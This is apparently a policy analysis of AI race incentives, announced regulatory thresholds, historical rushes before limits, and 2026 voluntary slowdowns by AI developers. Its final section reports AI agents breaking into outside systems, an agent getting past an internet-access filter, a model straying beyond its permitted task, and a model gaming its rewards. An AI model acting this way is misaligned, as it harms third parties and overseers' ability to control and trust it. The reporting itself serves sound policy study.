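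The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the models involve different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team learns how able its rivals are and then chooses once. It cannot observe or respond to its rivals' restraint or haste, so it learns only how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm learns what its rival is doing and can respond. A developer has less reason to speed up secretly if it expects its rivals to notice and respond.

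A rival that sees test scores for a developer's unreleased models can check whether the developer has kept to a slower pace, but it also learns how large the gap between them is. Sharing the scores is most likely to do harm if the developers are close together, think a small lead will decide everything, and have no agreement to check. If they already want to slow down and mainly doubt each other's word, sharing the scores could help a great deal.

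Gan considers a much more radical form of disclosure, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab bears all the danger that its own research adds, so the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs release findings late and keep some private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### An experiment with people

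These results are about idealised players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025 and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each participant chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The participant who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, which the two split if they tied.

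Only the winner, or both players after a tie, risked losing everything they had earned in the race. Someone who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the group, and someone who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn about £1.18 each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average £1.22 each in the 10% group, 54p in the 60% group and 14p in the 90% group.

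Participants still chose Unsafe most of the time. From the second round onwards, the share of Unsafe choices was 64.0% in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the data didn't support it. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict Unsafe choices either. The 10% group, which was added after the early results were seen, differed from each of the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, which was only just statistically significant.

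The strongest pattern came from unplanned analyses. In one regression, participants whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe themselves. This fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each player's best choice depends on the other's. But the estimate is fragile. Among participants who had just played Safe themselves, the odds were about 1.9 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe in the main analysis. In a regression that gives each pair its own baseline, the figure drops to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some pairs may simply have been more reckless than others from the start.

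The evidence is weaker still for the paper's title claim, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. Being ahead was associated with fewer Unsafe choices only among participants who had just chosen Safe, and with slightly more among those who had just chosen Unsafe. Even the first pattern was significant only when the analysis accounted for each participant's opening move.

A game like this can show that people often match a rival's risk-taking, even for small sums, but not that competition causes the risk-taking, because nobody played alone for comparison. Taking risks also endangered only the person who took them, and losing the race was safe, whereas the loser of a real AI race could suffer from the winner's disaster. Companies have boards, regulators and months in which to decide, and can talk to each other. Participants saw every move their rival made and received no warnings, so the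 experiment offers no direct evidence on hidden capabilities or on how developers would respond to a warning. Its most relevant result may be that, contrary to prediction, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference, which is some reason to doubt that news of greater danger would by itself make competitors more careful.

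## Can an announced threshold or start date make developers hurry?

An announced rule can give a developer a reason to hurry even if the developer has no rivals. If a government announces a rule that will take effect in a year, a developer may be able to avoid complying by finishing its work first. This incentive is strongest if the government grandfathers existing models, which means exempting them or giving them more time to comply.

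Suppose a government announces on 1 January that, from the following 1 January, developers must put every new model through six months of outside testing before anyone uses it, including their own researchers. Models finished before the start date are permanently exempt. One developer expects to finish training a model on 1 March, two months after the rule takes effect, so it could first use the model on 1 September. If it hurries and finishes just before the start date, it can use the model immediately, about eight months sooner.

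Let v be the value of a month's use of the new model, d the number of months by which the developer brings the run forward, D the delay that the rule imposes, and C the cost of hurrying. Hurrying pays when

C < v × d (with no rule)

C < v × (d + D) (with the rule and the exemption)

If a month's use is worth $300 million and hurrying costs $1 billion, the developer would keep to its schedule without the rule, because hurrying would bring in only $600 million. With the rule, hurrying would bring in $2.4 billion, because of the exemption for existing models. If those models also had to go through six months of testing from the start date, the hurried model would be ready on 1 July, two months ahead of the unhurried one, and hurrying would again bring in only $600 million. A temporary exemption can be almost as tempting as a permanent one, because a developer that replaces its model within a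 year gains little from a third year of exemption.

The rush would shorten the lead time only a little. Suppose the developer has already passed a milestone, and the new model makes its research 20% faster. If it has the model in January, instead of in March as it would without the rule, its research will be about 12 days' work further along. Compared with a rule that had no exemption, the developer would gain eight months of faster research, which adds about seven weeks' work.

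Usable time could shrink more. If the hurried model is the one that passes the milestone, and officials rely on the mandatory tests to find out, they won't know until the developer finishes a model that the rule covers. If that takes four months, four months of the lead time will have passed before testing begins. Without the rush, testing would have started on the day the milestone arrived.

### How the type of threshold changes the response

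Governments can tie a rule to something other than a date, and some of these triggers give developers more reason to hide than to hurry. The table shows the response that seems most likely to each trigger.

| Threshold | Likely response | Effect on the time available |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | Finish or release early | Shortens the lead time slightly, and cuts usable time if exempt models go untested |
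| Training compute | Stay just below, or move compute to stages that the rule doesn't count | Delays detection |
| Measured capability | Postpone the test, keep the model internal or dispute the score | Delays detection |
| Company size | None from the largest developers | Leaves smaller developers unwatched |
| Developer's own declaration | Declare late, or define the milestone narrowly | Delays detection |

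A training-compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. New York's law uses 10^26. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recommends such thresholds partly because developers can estimate compute before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. Developers can also use those estimates to keep a training run just below the threshold.

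Staying below a fixed compute threshold also limits a developer less over time. The article cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. After eighteen months, a developer that had never raised its compute could train a model that would have needed four times as much at the start. Staying below the threshold might slow the developer at first, which would lengthen the lead time, but officials who relied on the threshold wouldn't hear about the model.

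Developers also have some room in what they count, because there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. EU law also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. A developer under a narrower definition could shift its spending to later stages. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers increasingly get better results by having models reason for longer when people use them, and that a threshold based on pre-training would miss these gains.

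Capability thresholds are closer to what officials care about, but they are easier to dispute. If a rule had applied once a developer's models were improving 1.5 times as fast as before, Anthropic could have cited the low end of METR's range, 1.1, to argue that the rule did not yet apply.

A developer could also keep the model internal, if the rule covers only released models. This wouldn't slow its research and might speed it up, because the chips that would have served the model to customers could run experiments instead. Outsiders would lose the chance to see what the model can do.

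A size threshold hardly affects the companies most likely to reach a milestone first. New York's strictest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter alone. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal law grew out of a framework that would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The spending test matters for a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which could do a great deal of AI research and stay outside New York's strictest duties. New York also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 wouldn't count as large until 2028, a delay that could last most of the lead time before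 rapid AI acceleration.

If a rule depends on a developer's own declaration, the developer can decide when the rule starts to apply. In its prospectus, Anthropic stopped short of saying that it had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", although Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has.

### When the milestone becomes a goal

A milestone chosen as a warning can also become a goal that developers compete to reach first. OpenAI has publicly set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in September it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated research "intern". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a similar plan. A public target gives managers a date to plan around and lets investors hold them to it, so it could well make a developer hurry.

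However, the companies chose these goals themselves, without waiting for a government to name a threshold. A target date may also just reflect when managers already expected to finish. An official milestone would probably do little to make the leading developers more ambitious, though it might matter more to a company that is further behind and unsure what to aim for.

Companies also have reason to declare a milestone early if doing so brings prestige, and to delay if it triggers legal duties. OpenAI had good reason to announce its "intern" as soon as it could defend the claim, because the announcement brought attention and triggered no legal restriction. If the announcement had obliged the company to stop training, it would have had reason to wait and to define the term more strictly. Companies are open about such milestones now, but they might not remain so under a rule that penalised them.

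### Which rules would reward a rush?

As of December 2026, the laws in force or on the way give developers of frontier models little reason to hurry. EU law comes closest to the grandfathering in the example. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to meet duties that include documenting their models and summarising the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirm that developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that date in 2025. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows the same deadline after the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Omnibus.

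The extra time may also cover later versions of a model. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, so Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) argues that the original developer can keep improving an old model without losing the extension, unless it does a new large pre-training run. In earlier working documents, the Commission would have treated an update as a new model if it used more than a third of the original training compute. It now applies that test only to other companies that modify the model.

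Even so, hurrying to meet the August 2025 date would have gained a developer very little. The Commission couldn't fine anyone until 2 August 2026, so the exemption spared a developer only one year of enforceable duties, on a model that was already ageing. Some of those duties are also light for older models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who can't find information about old training data, or could do so only with a disproportionate burden, may leave gaps in their summary of training data if they explain them.

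Developers also couldn't avoid reporting a large run by finishing it after the start date. Clifford Chance notes that any company that had trained, was training or planned to train a systemic-risk model for later release had to tell the Commission within two weeks of 2 August 2025. That wording appears to leave out models that a developer intends only for its own research, the kind that matters most for the lead time.

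Developers would gain more from rushing under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that decides who gets access to education. According to EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Only those intended for public authorities must eventually comply, by 2 August 2030. According to the Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, a company that has sold just one unit before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without certification.

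That is close to the permanent exemption in the example. Companies have until 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But companies benefit from the exemption by freezing a design, which suits a medical device better than software that changes every month. A rush to sell such products would also do little to speed up AI research.

Developers also have less reason to spend money beating a deadline if the government often postpones its deadlines. The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them by sixteen months because standards and national authorities weren't ready. A company that had spent heavily to get a product out by July 2026 would have wasted much of the money.

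New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its duties apply to the developer rather than to a particular model and continue from year to year, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Large developers must register, publish a safety framework and submit summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, currently every quarter. By finishing a model in December 2026, a developer could avoid only the report required when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and only until the next big update.

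The penalties are also too small to explain a rush. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million in under half an hour.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and its annual independent audits begin in 2028, according to Tam in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Because the audits recur and check whether a developer is complying with the law, a developer probably couldn't avoid them by finishing a particular model in 2027.

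No federal rule in the United States requires developers to notify the government about a training run or a milestone. President Biden's 2023 executive order had a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Federal measures are now voluntary, and Tam notes that the bills in Congress have not become law.

Some of the proposals deal directly with AI that does AI research. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that companies disclose how they use AI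 to develop models. Developers can't time a training run to beat a rule that has no start date. They might still speed up their work overall if they expected strict limits, but disclosure and audits would burden them much less than a six-month wait.

Anthropic's draft bill would go further and let the government ask a federal judge to block a model that posed an extreme near-term risk. The power would cover a model's use as well as its release, so releasing a model early would not protect its developer.

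### Has any developer hurried to beat a rule?

The clearest case so far is evidence against a rush. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). Releasing it six days earlier would have given the company two more years to comply with the EU's rules. Google released Gemini 3 that November, and the French company Mistral released new models around the start of December. One case can't settle the question, since OpenAI may have tried to finish in July and failed. But a company that cared much about the extra two years would probably have released some version of the model in time.

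OpenAI seems to have hurried its paperwork, and to have responded more to enforcement than to the legal start date. In December 2025, four months after the duty to summarise training data began, Open Future complained that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of theirs. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the Commission could start to impose fines.

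OpenAI also declared in that document that GPT-5.5 was not a modification of an earlier model, and it declared the same about GPT-6 Astra in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It therefore did not try to bring either model under the extension for older models.

None of these cases provides direct evidence that a developer sped up a training run to beat a rule. They are also poor tests of whether developers would do so, because they had so little to gain from beating these rules. A developer that ignores a chance to postpone some documentation might still hurry if a rule were about to ban large training runs.

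A release shortly before a deadline would be weak evidence that the deadline hurried it. If the leading developers together release a new model every two weeks on average, at random times, we would expect two releases in the four weeks before a deadline. Four or more would still occur by chance about one time in seven, so we would need to see about six to be reasonably confident that something unusual had happened.

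A better test would compare models that a rule covers with similar models that it doesn't, such as those below a compute threshold. If developers had rushed, releases of covered models should cluster before the rule's start date and then become scarce for a while, with no such pattern among the others. This comparison would detect only early releases. To see whether a developer had hurried training, someone would need internal records of the finish date it had planned before the government announced the rule, the actual finish date, and any chips it added or tests it shortened after the announcement. Evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, could collect these records.

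The EU's high-risk deadline of 2 December 2027 should be a cleaner test than any so far, because the exemption is generous and companies know the date well in advance. Researchers could count the high-risk products that first go on sale that autumn and compare that with the number of other AI products launched. A surge would show that AI companies will hurry when an exemption is valuable enough. It wouldn't show that frontier developers could bring a large training run forward by months, which is much harder than selling one unit of a finished product early.

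## What happened in other fields when limits were announced in advance?

AI developers have so far had little to gain from acting before a rule takes effect, but landowners, weapons laboratories, navies and chip buyers sometimes have. Some of them left records good enough to measure how much they hurried.

### Felling trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees in the American South. Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners may not damage its habitat once the birds have moved in. Under guidelines from 1985, private owners were to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony, and estimates of the lost timber income ran from $30,000 to $200,000 a colony. But an owner with no woodpeckers could legally cut down all the pines, which would keep the birds from settling there.

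Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, set out when this pays:

p × q × (B − A) > C

Here p is the chance that woodpeckers settle on the land, q is the chance that the government finds them, B is the profit from a normal harvest, A is the smaller income from restricted land, and C is the cost of felling the trees before their best age. Stricter enforcement raises q, which makes early felling more attractive.

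Lueck and Michael tested this on 1,199 private plots in North Carolina that the US Forest Service surveyed in the mid-1980s and again around 1990. They estimated that a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being felled if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171. Owners near many colonies also felled their trees about three years younger. Lueck and Michael think it more plausible that a few owners changed their plans drastically than that everyone cut slightly sooner. By their highest estimate, owners felled about 15,000 extra acres, which is under 2% of the 961,000 acres of suitable pine. The share was about 6% in the Sandhills, the region with the most birds.

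The effect is statistically significant when Lueck and Michael count colonies within 10 or 15 miles, but not within 5. Their regressions also don't control for region, so anything else that led Sandhills owners to fell early would look like an effect of the law. Later history gives the law's critics some support. By the mid-1990s the government had roughly halved the required acreage and offered owners who protected their existing birds an exemption from further restrictions. Lueck and Michael's 2004 draft paper, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, found little evidence of early felling in the 1990s.

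These owners were responding to a risk with no set start date. A published map of protected habitat is closer to an announced threshold. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) estimate in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* that such a map sped up land development by about a year. Land on the map also lost value when the map came out, so buyers evidently expected the restrictions to cost them money. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report of a far larger response in 1999, when North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands and landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much within a few months as in a normal year.

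### Nuclear tests before a ban

When a moratorium on nuclear testing began to look likely in late 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission and its two weapons laboratories responded by asking for more tests than ever before, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II*. *Hardtack I* (Meade, 2022) recounts that President Eisenhower reluctantly allowed 35 tests, which it was hoped would be enough to keep weapons development going. The tests ended on 18 August 1958.

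Four days later, Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing from 31 October, which gave ten weeks' notice. In late August he approved another series in Nevada, and the laboratories carried out 37 tests between 12 September and 30 October. On the last night, the crew had one more device hanging from a balloon, ready to fire, but lowered and disarmed it shortly after midnight. The Soviet Union, which had paused its tests in March, resumed in September and continued until 3 November, according to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985).

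Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 55 tests worldwide in 1957, 116 in 1958 and none in 1959. The American total rose from 18 in 1956 to 32 in 1957 and 77 in 1958. If it had grown at the same rate in 1958 as in 1957, there would have been about 57 American tests that year, which would leave about 20 attributable to the moratorium. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* also attributes the burst of testing partly to the momentum of the arms race. The 37 tests in Hardtack II were not all equally valuable, since 18 were safety tests, some of which were meant to produce no nuclear yield.

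The laboratories could move this fast because they had already proposed a Nevada series, which Eisenhower had held back for fear of damaging the disarmament talks. The two weeks between his approval and the first test are therefore weak evidence of how quickly anyone could have prepared a test from scratch.

Even with the rush, the moratorium reduced American testing. The United States ran 87 tests from 1958 to 1961, or about 22 a year, compared with 32 in 1957. The Soviet Union averaged about 23 a year, up from 16 in 1957, because it ended the moratorium with 45 tests in 65 days from 1 September 1961. According to the foreword to Ogle's book, the Soviet programme showed every sign of careful preparation. Most of the Soviet increase thus came after the limit, when the Soviet Union had prepared to resume testing and the United States had dismantled much of its testing equipment.

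The test-ban treaty of 1996 produced a much smaller rush. In June 1995, President Chirac ended a three-year French moratorium and planned eight tests by May 1996, after which France would sign the treaty. Los Angeles Times' *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1995) reports that the tests were meant to give French scientists the data to replace live tests with computer simulations. France held six and signed in September 1996, according to *Fifteenth anniversary of France's last nuclear test* by the CTBTO, the treaty's preparatory organisation. China wanted smaller, more potent warheads before testing ended (Wisconsin Project, 1999), but it held only two tests a year in 1995 and 1996, the same number as in 1994. The United States, Russia and Britain held none, so the world total for the two years was ten.

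### A battleship finished just in time

In the summer of 1921, the United States invited the main naval powers to Washington to discuss limits on their fleets. Japan declared its new battleship *Mutsu* complete on 24 October, less than three weeks before the conference opened. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes regarded the ship as unfinished and proposed scrapping it along with other battleships under construction. The Japanese delegation refused.

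The treaty of February 1922 let Japan keep the *Mutsu* and scrap an older ship instead. In exchange, the United States could finish two battleships it had offered to scrap, and Britain could build two new ones. Hughes's plan would have left the world with two battleships carrying 16-inch guns, but the treaty led to seven. The total number of battleships didn't rise by as much, because the Americans and the British had to scrap older ships.

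Japan had laid the ship down in 1918, so any hurry could only have affected the last few months of work. It affected the treaty much more than the ship, because once Japan had kept a disputed ship, the other countries demanded compensation. An AI rule that exempts finished models could run into the same trouble. If one developer persuaded a regulator to count a half-tested model as finished, its rivals would ask for similar treatment, and the limit would loosen for everyone.

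### Buying chips before export controls

The United States gave almost no notice of its first broad controls on AI chip exports to China, in October 2022, but buyers could see that more might follow. By August 2023, the press reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, most for delivery in 2024. New American rules in October 2023 were due to take effect after 30 days, but within a week the government told Nvidia that they applied to its chips immediately. Buyers therefore gained little by ordering early if Nvidia had not yet shipped the chips.

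Chinese companies did better with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Press reports described them stockpiling it in the summer of 2024, and put China's share of Samsung's revenue from it at about 30% in the first half of that year. The United States restricted exports of it that December.

In March 2023, the Dutch government announced that it would restrict exports of some machines made by ASML, the dominant supplier of equipment that prints circuits onto chips. The rule took effect in September, and ASML could keep shipping under existing licences until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% in the third.

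Much of that jump probably had other causes. ASML said it was mostly filling orders from 2022 or earlier, which it could do because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. Many of the machines were also older models that the new rule didn't cover. We can't tell from the share of sales how much of the jump came from a rush to buy before the controls, and nobody outside the companies knows what the buyers would have ordered without the threat of controls.

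### The green paradox

Economists have studied rushes to act before a limit begins most closely in energy. Suppose the owner of a coal deposit can sell a tonne for a profit of $20 today or $26 in five years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later sale is worth $20.37 today, so the owner waits. If the government announces a carbon tax that will take $5 off the later profit, waiting is worth $16.45, and the owner sells now. When many owners do this, coal becomes cheaper, people burn more of it, and emissions rise before the policy begins. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the green paradox.

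Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf point out in *Going Full Circle* that most research on this effect is stylised theory that doesn't assess how much the effect matters for policy. Two tests with real data led to different conclusions.

Lemoine (2013), in *Green Expectations*, argues that an expected carbon price should already be holding down the price of coal, so the price should jump if the policy collapses. In 2010 the US Senate abandoned climate legislation that would have reduced emissions after 2013, and coal futures did produce unusually high returns. In the published version, the response appears to come through coal storage. *Green expectations* estimates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide before it failed, roughly 0.2% of a year's American emissions. The estimate rests on one political event and on several assumptions used to convert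 a price movement into tons of carbon dioxide.

The US Acid Rain Program, signed into law in November 1990, capped sulphur dioxide emissions from the dirtiest coal-burning power plants from 1995. Theory predicts that mine owners would sell more coal before the cap took effect, especially high-sulphur coal, which the cap would make hardest to sell. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) tested this in *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, using the price, quantity and sulphur content of coal delivered to power plants. Prices clearly fell, and there was some indication that plants used more coal, but they did not switch to higher-sulphur coal. The researchers conclude that the incentive to sell early may have been at work, but that market conditions and other regulations kept it from raising emissions.

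The fall in prices suggests that mine owners wanted to hurry. They needed buyers, though, and a power plant burns extra coal only if someone wants the electricity.

### What made hurrying pay

The table compares the cases. Notice is the time from the announcement, or from the first clear sign of a limit, to the date the limit applied or would have applied.

| Case | Notice | What hurrying secured | Room to go faster | Response |
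|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker habitat, 1984–90 | No fixed date | Land free of restrictions | Large, since the trees were grown | Chance of felling up about 7 points |
| American nuclear tests, 1958 | 10 weeks, after months of warning signs | Data for later weapons work | Large, since plans were ready | 77 tests, up from 32 |
| French nuclear tests, 1995–96 | About 15 months | Data for simulations | Moderate | 6 tests after three years of none |
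| *Mutsu*, 1921 | About 4 months | The right to keep a ship | Small, since the ship was nearly done | 1 ship kept, 4 more allowed to others |
| ASML machines, 2023 | 6 to 9 months | Machines to use for years | Limited by ASML's output | China's share of sales from 8% to 46% |
| US coal, 1990–95 | About 4 years | Sales before demand fell | Small, since demand was limited | Lower prices, no clear rise in emissions |

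In every case where people clearly hurried, they kept their gains after the limit took effect. The woodpecker law never applied to land without trees, and a test ban couldn't erase the results of earlier tests. Capacity seems to have mattered more than the length of the notice, which matters most to people who need time to build something. The coal industry had four years and did little, while the American laboratories had ten weeks and carried out 37 tests because they already had a proposal.

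People hurried even when they were being watched. Early felling was legal, and governments announced many of their nuclear tests. If officials can see everything after a rule begins but can't act before then, better monitoring gives people more reason to finish early, as a higher q does for the landowners.

These cases can show that a rush is possible and what it looked like, but not how often announced limits cause one. People write about rushes because they are dramatic, and they seldom write about the many rules that took effect without a rush.

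### How far the cases carry over to AI research

A pine cut in 1988 can't be cut again in 1998, so cutting early partly moves a later harvest forward. In AI research, a better training method found during a notice period leaves later discoveries available and may help researchers reach them sooner. In the earlier example with an 18-month lead time, suppose that a rush right after the milestone adds a gain worth 5% of the distance to rapid acceleration. That gain shortens the lead time by 0.9 months without feedback and by about 2 months with k = 2. A rush in AI research could therefore do more damage than an equally large rush to cut timber.

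AI developers may have less room to hurry than the nuclear laboratories had in 1958. Suppose that on the day of the milestone, a government announces a rule that will halve the speed of research in six months. If nobody hurried, the rule would lengthen the lead time from 18 months to 30. A developer that is already racing could perhaps work 10–40% faster during the notice period, which would cut the lead time to between 25.2 and 28.8 months and undo 10–40% of the 12 months the rule added. The lead time would still be much longer than with no rule, just as the 1958 moratorium led to fewer American tests than the 1957 rate would have produced. But if a rule barely slowed research, the rush could shorten the lead time by more than the rule lengthened it.

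The size of a rush would then depend heavily on what unreleased models developers already have. Training a new model takes months and many chips, but a developer could release a finished model, or start using it in its own research, within days. A rule that exempted models already in use would probably bring forward more releases than training runs.

France's last tests suggest a motive that none of the models of racing includes. France hurried to gather what it needed to live with the ban. A developer expecting a cap on training compute might likewise do one very large training run before the cap applied, then use that model's outputs to train smaller models within the cap. This would shorten the lead time at first and weaken the cap afterwards, even if the developer fully complied.

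Stockpiling before a limit applies most directly to chips, since computing power is an input to AI research. If a government announced a limit on how many chips a developer could buy, developers would have good reason to buy early, and the chips would keep working for years after the limit took effect. Chipmakers can't quickly raise their output, and Chinese customers faced a similar constraint when they waited for ASML's machines. But one developer can still outbid others for existing chips.

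## Have AI developers slowed down voluntarily, and for how long?

Several AI developers slowed parts of their work in 2026, although no law required them to. OpenAI and Anthropic did so mostly because their own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into other people's computers. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a misconfiguration left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet.

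The table lists the main slowdowns. Many involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error on practice tasks called environments. The details for the spring and summer come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

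| When | Developer | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | Why | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Flawed environments arrived faster than staff could check them | Repairs to existing environments |
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model | Smaller training runs, other research, products |
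| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than the two-week pause | The same | Smaller training runs and tests |
| August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | Its three incidents | Other tests |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, and longer for some | The same | Lower-risk training |
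| By mid-September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools | Until it trusted new safeguards | An agent got around a block on internet access | Products built on released models |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model didn't reliably stay within its permitted task | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
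| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | A precaution | Smaller research projects |

### How much did the developers stop?

Most of OpenAI kept working during its two-week pause. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). A partial pause like this adds less to the lead time than the two weeks a complete halt would have added, because staff and chips can move to other experiments. OpenAI still reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

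The monitoring that OpenAI introduced at the same time could matter more, because it stayed in place after training resumed. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. If all research compute needed that much monitoring, and research speed followed the square root of compute, an 18-month lead time would grow by about 1.7 months. The real effect must be smaller, because much of a developer's research compute goes to work that doesn't need this monitoring.

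OpenAI's September pause sounds broader. The company said that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That report linked the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training slipped past a filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI tied the restart to its confidence in new safeguards and gave no end date. Meanwhile, its products kept expanding. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) updated its safety document for GPT-6 Astra to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

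Two entries in the table are delayed releases, which may not have slowed research at all, since a developer can still use an unreleased model internally. They are OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026) and Meta's Muse (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who leads a rival developer, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

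Developers mostly stopped after something had gone wrong, partly because their tests had missed the problem. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Astra was an exception because OpenAI's tests detected the risk before any incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model within days, about four weeks after the warning.

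Anthropic's April freeze also came before the July incidents. In February, the company had discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had started gaming its rewards and leaving notes in its code for a reviewer nobody had mentioned. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

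Even so, METR's central estimate is that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, over a period that includes the April freeze and the August pauses. Freezes and pauses like these may not lengthen the lead time much, and some might even shorten it, since a model trained on better tasks is probably better at research.

Anthropic's latest delay is the longest whose length is known. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company will start pre-training its next frontier model at least six weeks late, to improve its alignment and its protection against theft. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*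 quotes his promise to extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. January will therefore be a better test of the company's restraint than November was, because starting the run on the new date would be easier than delaying it again.

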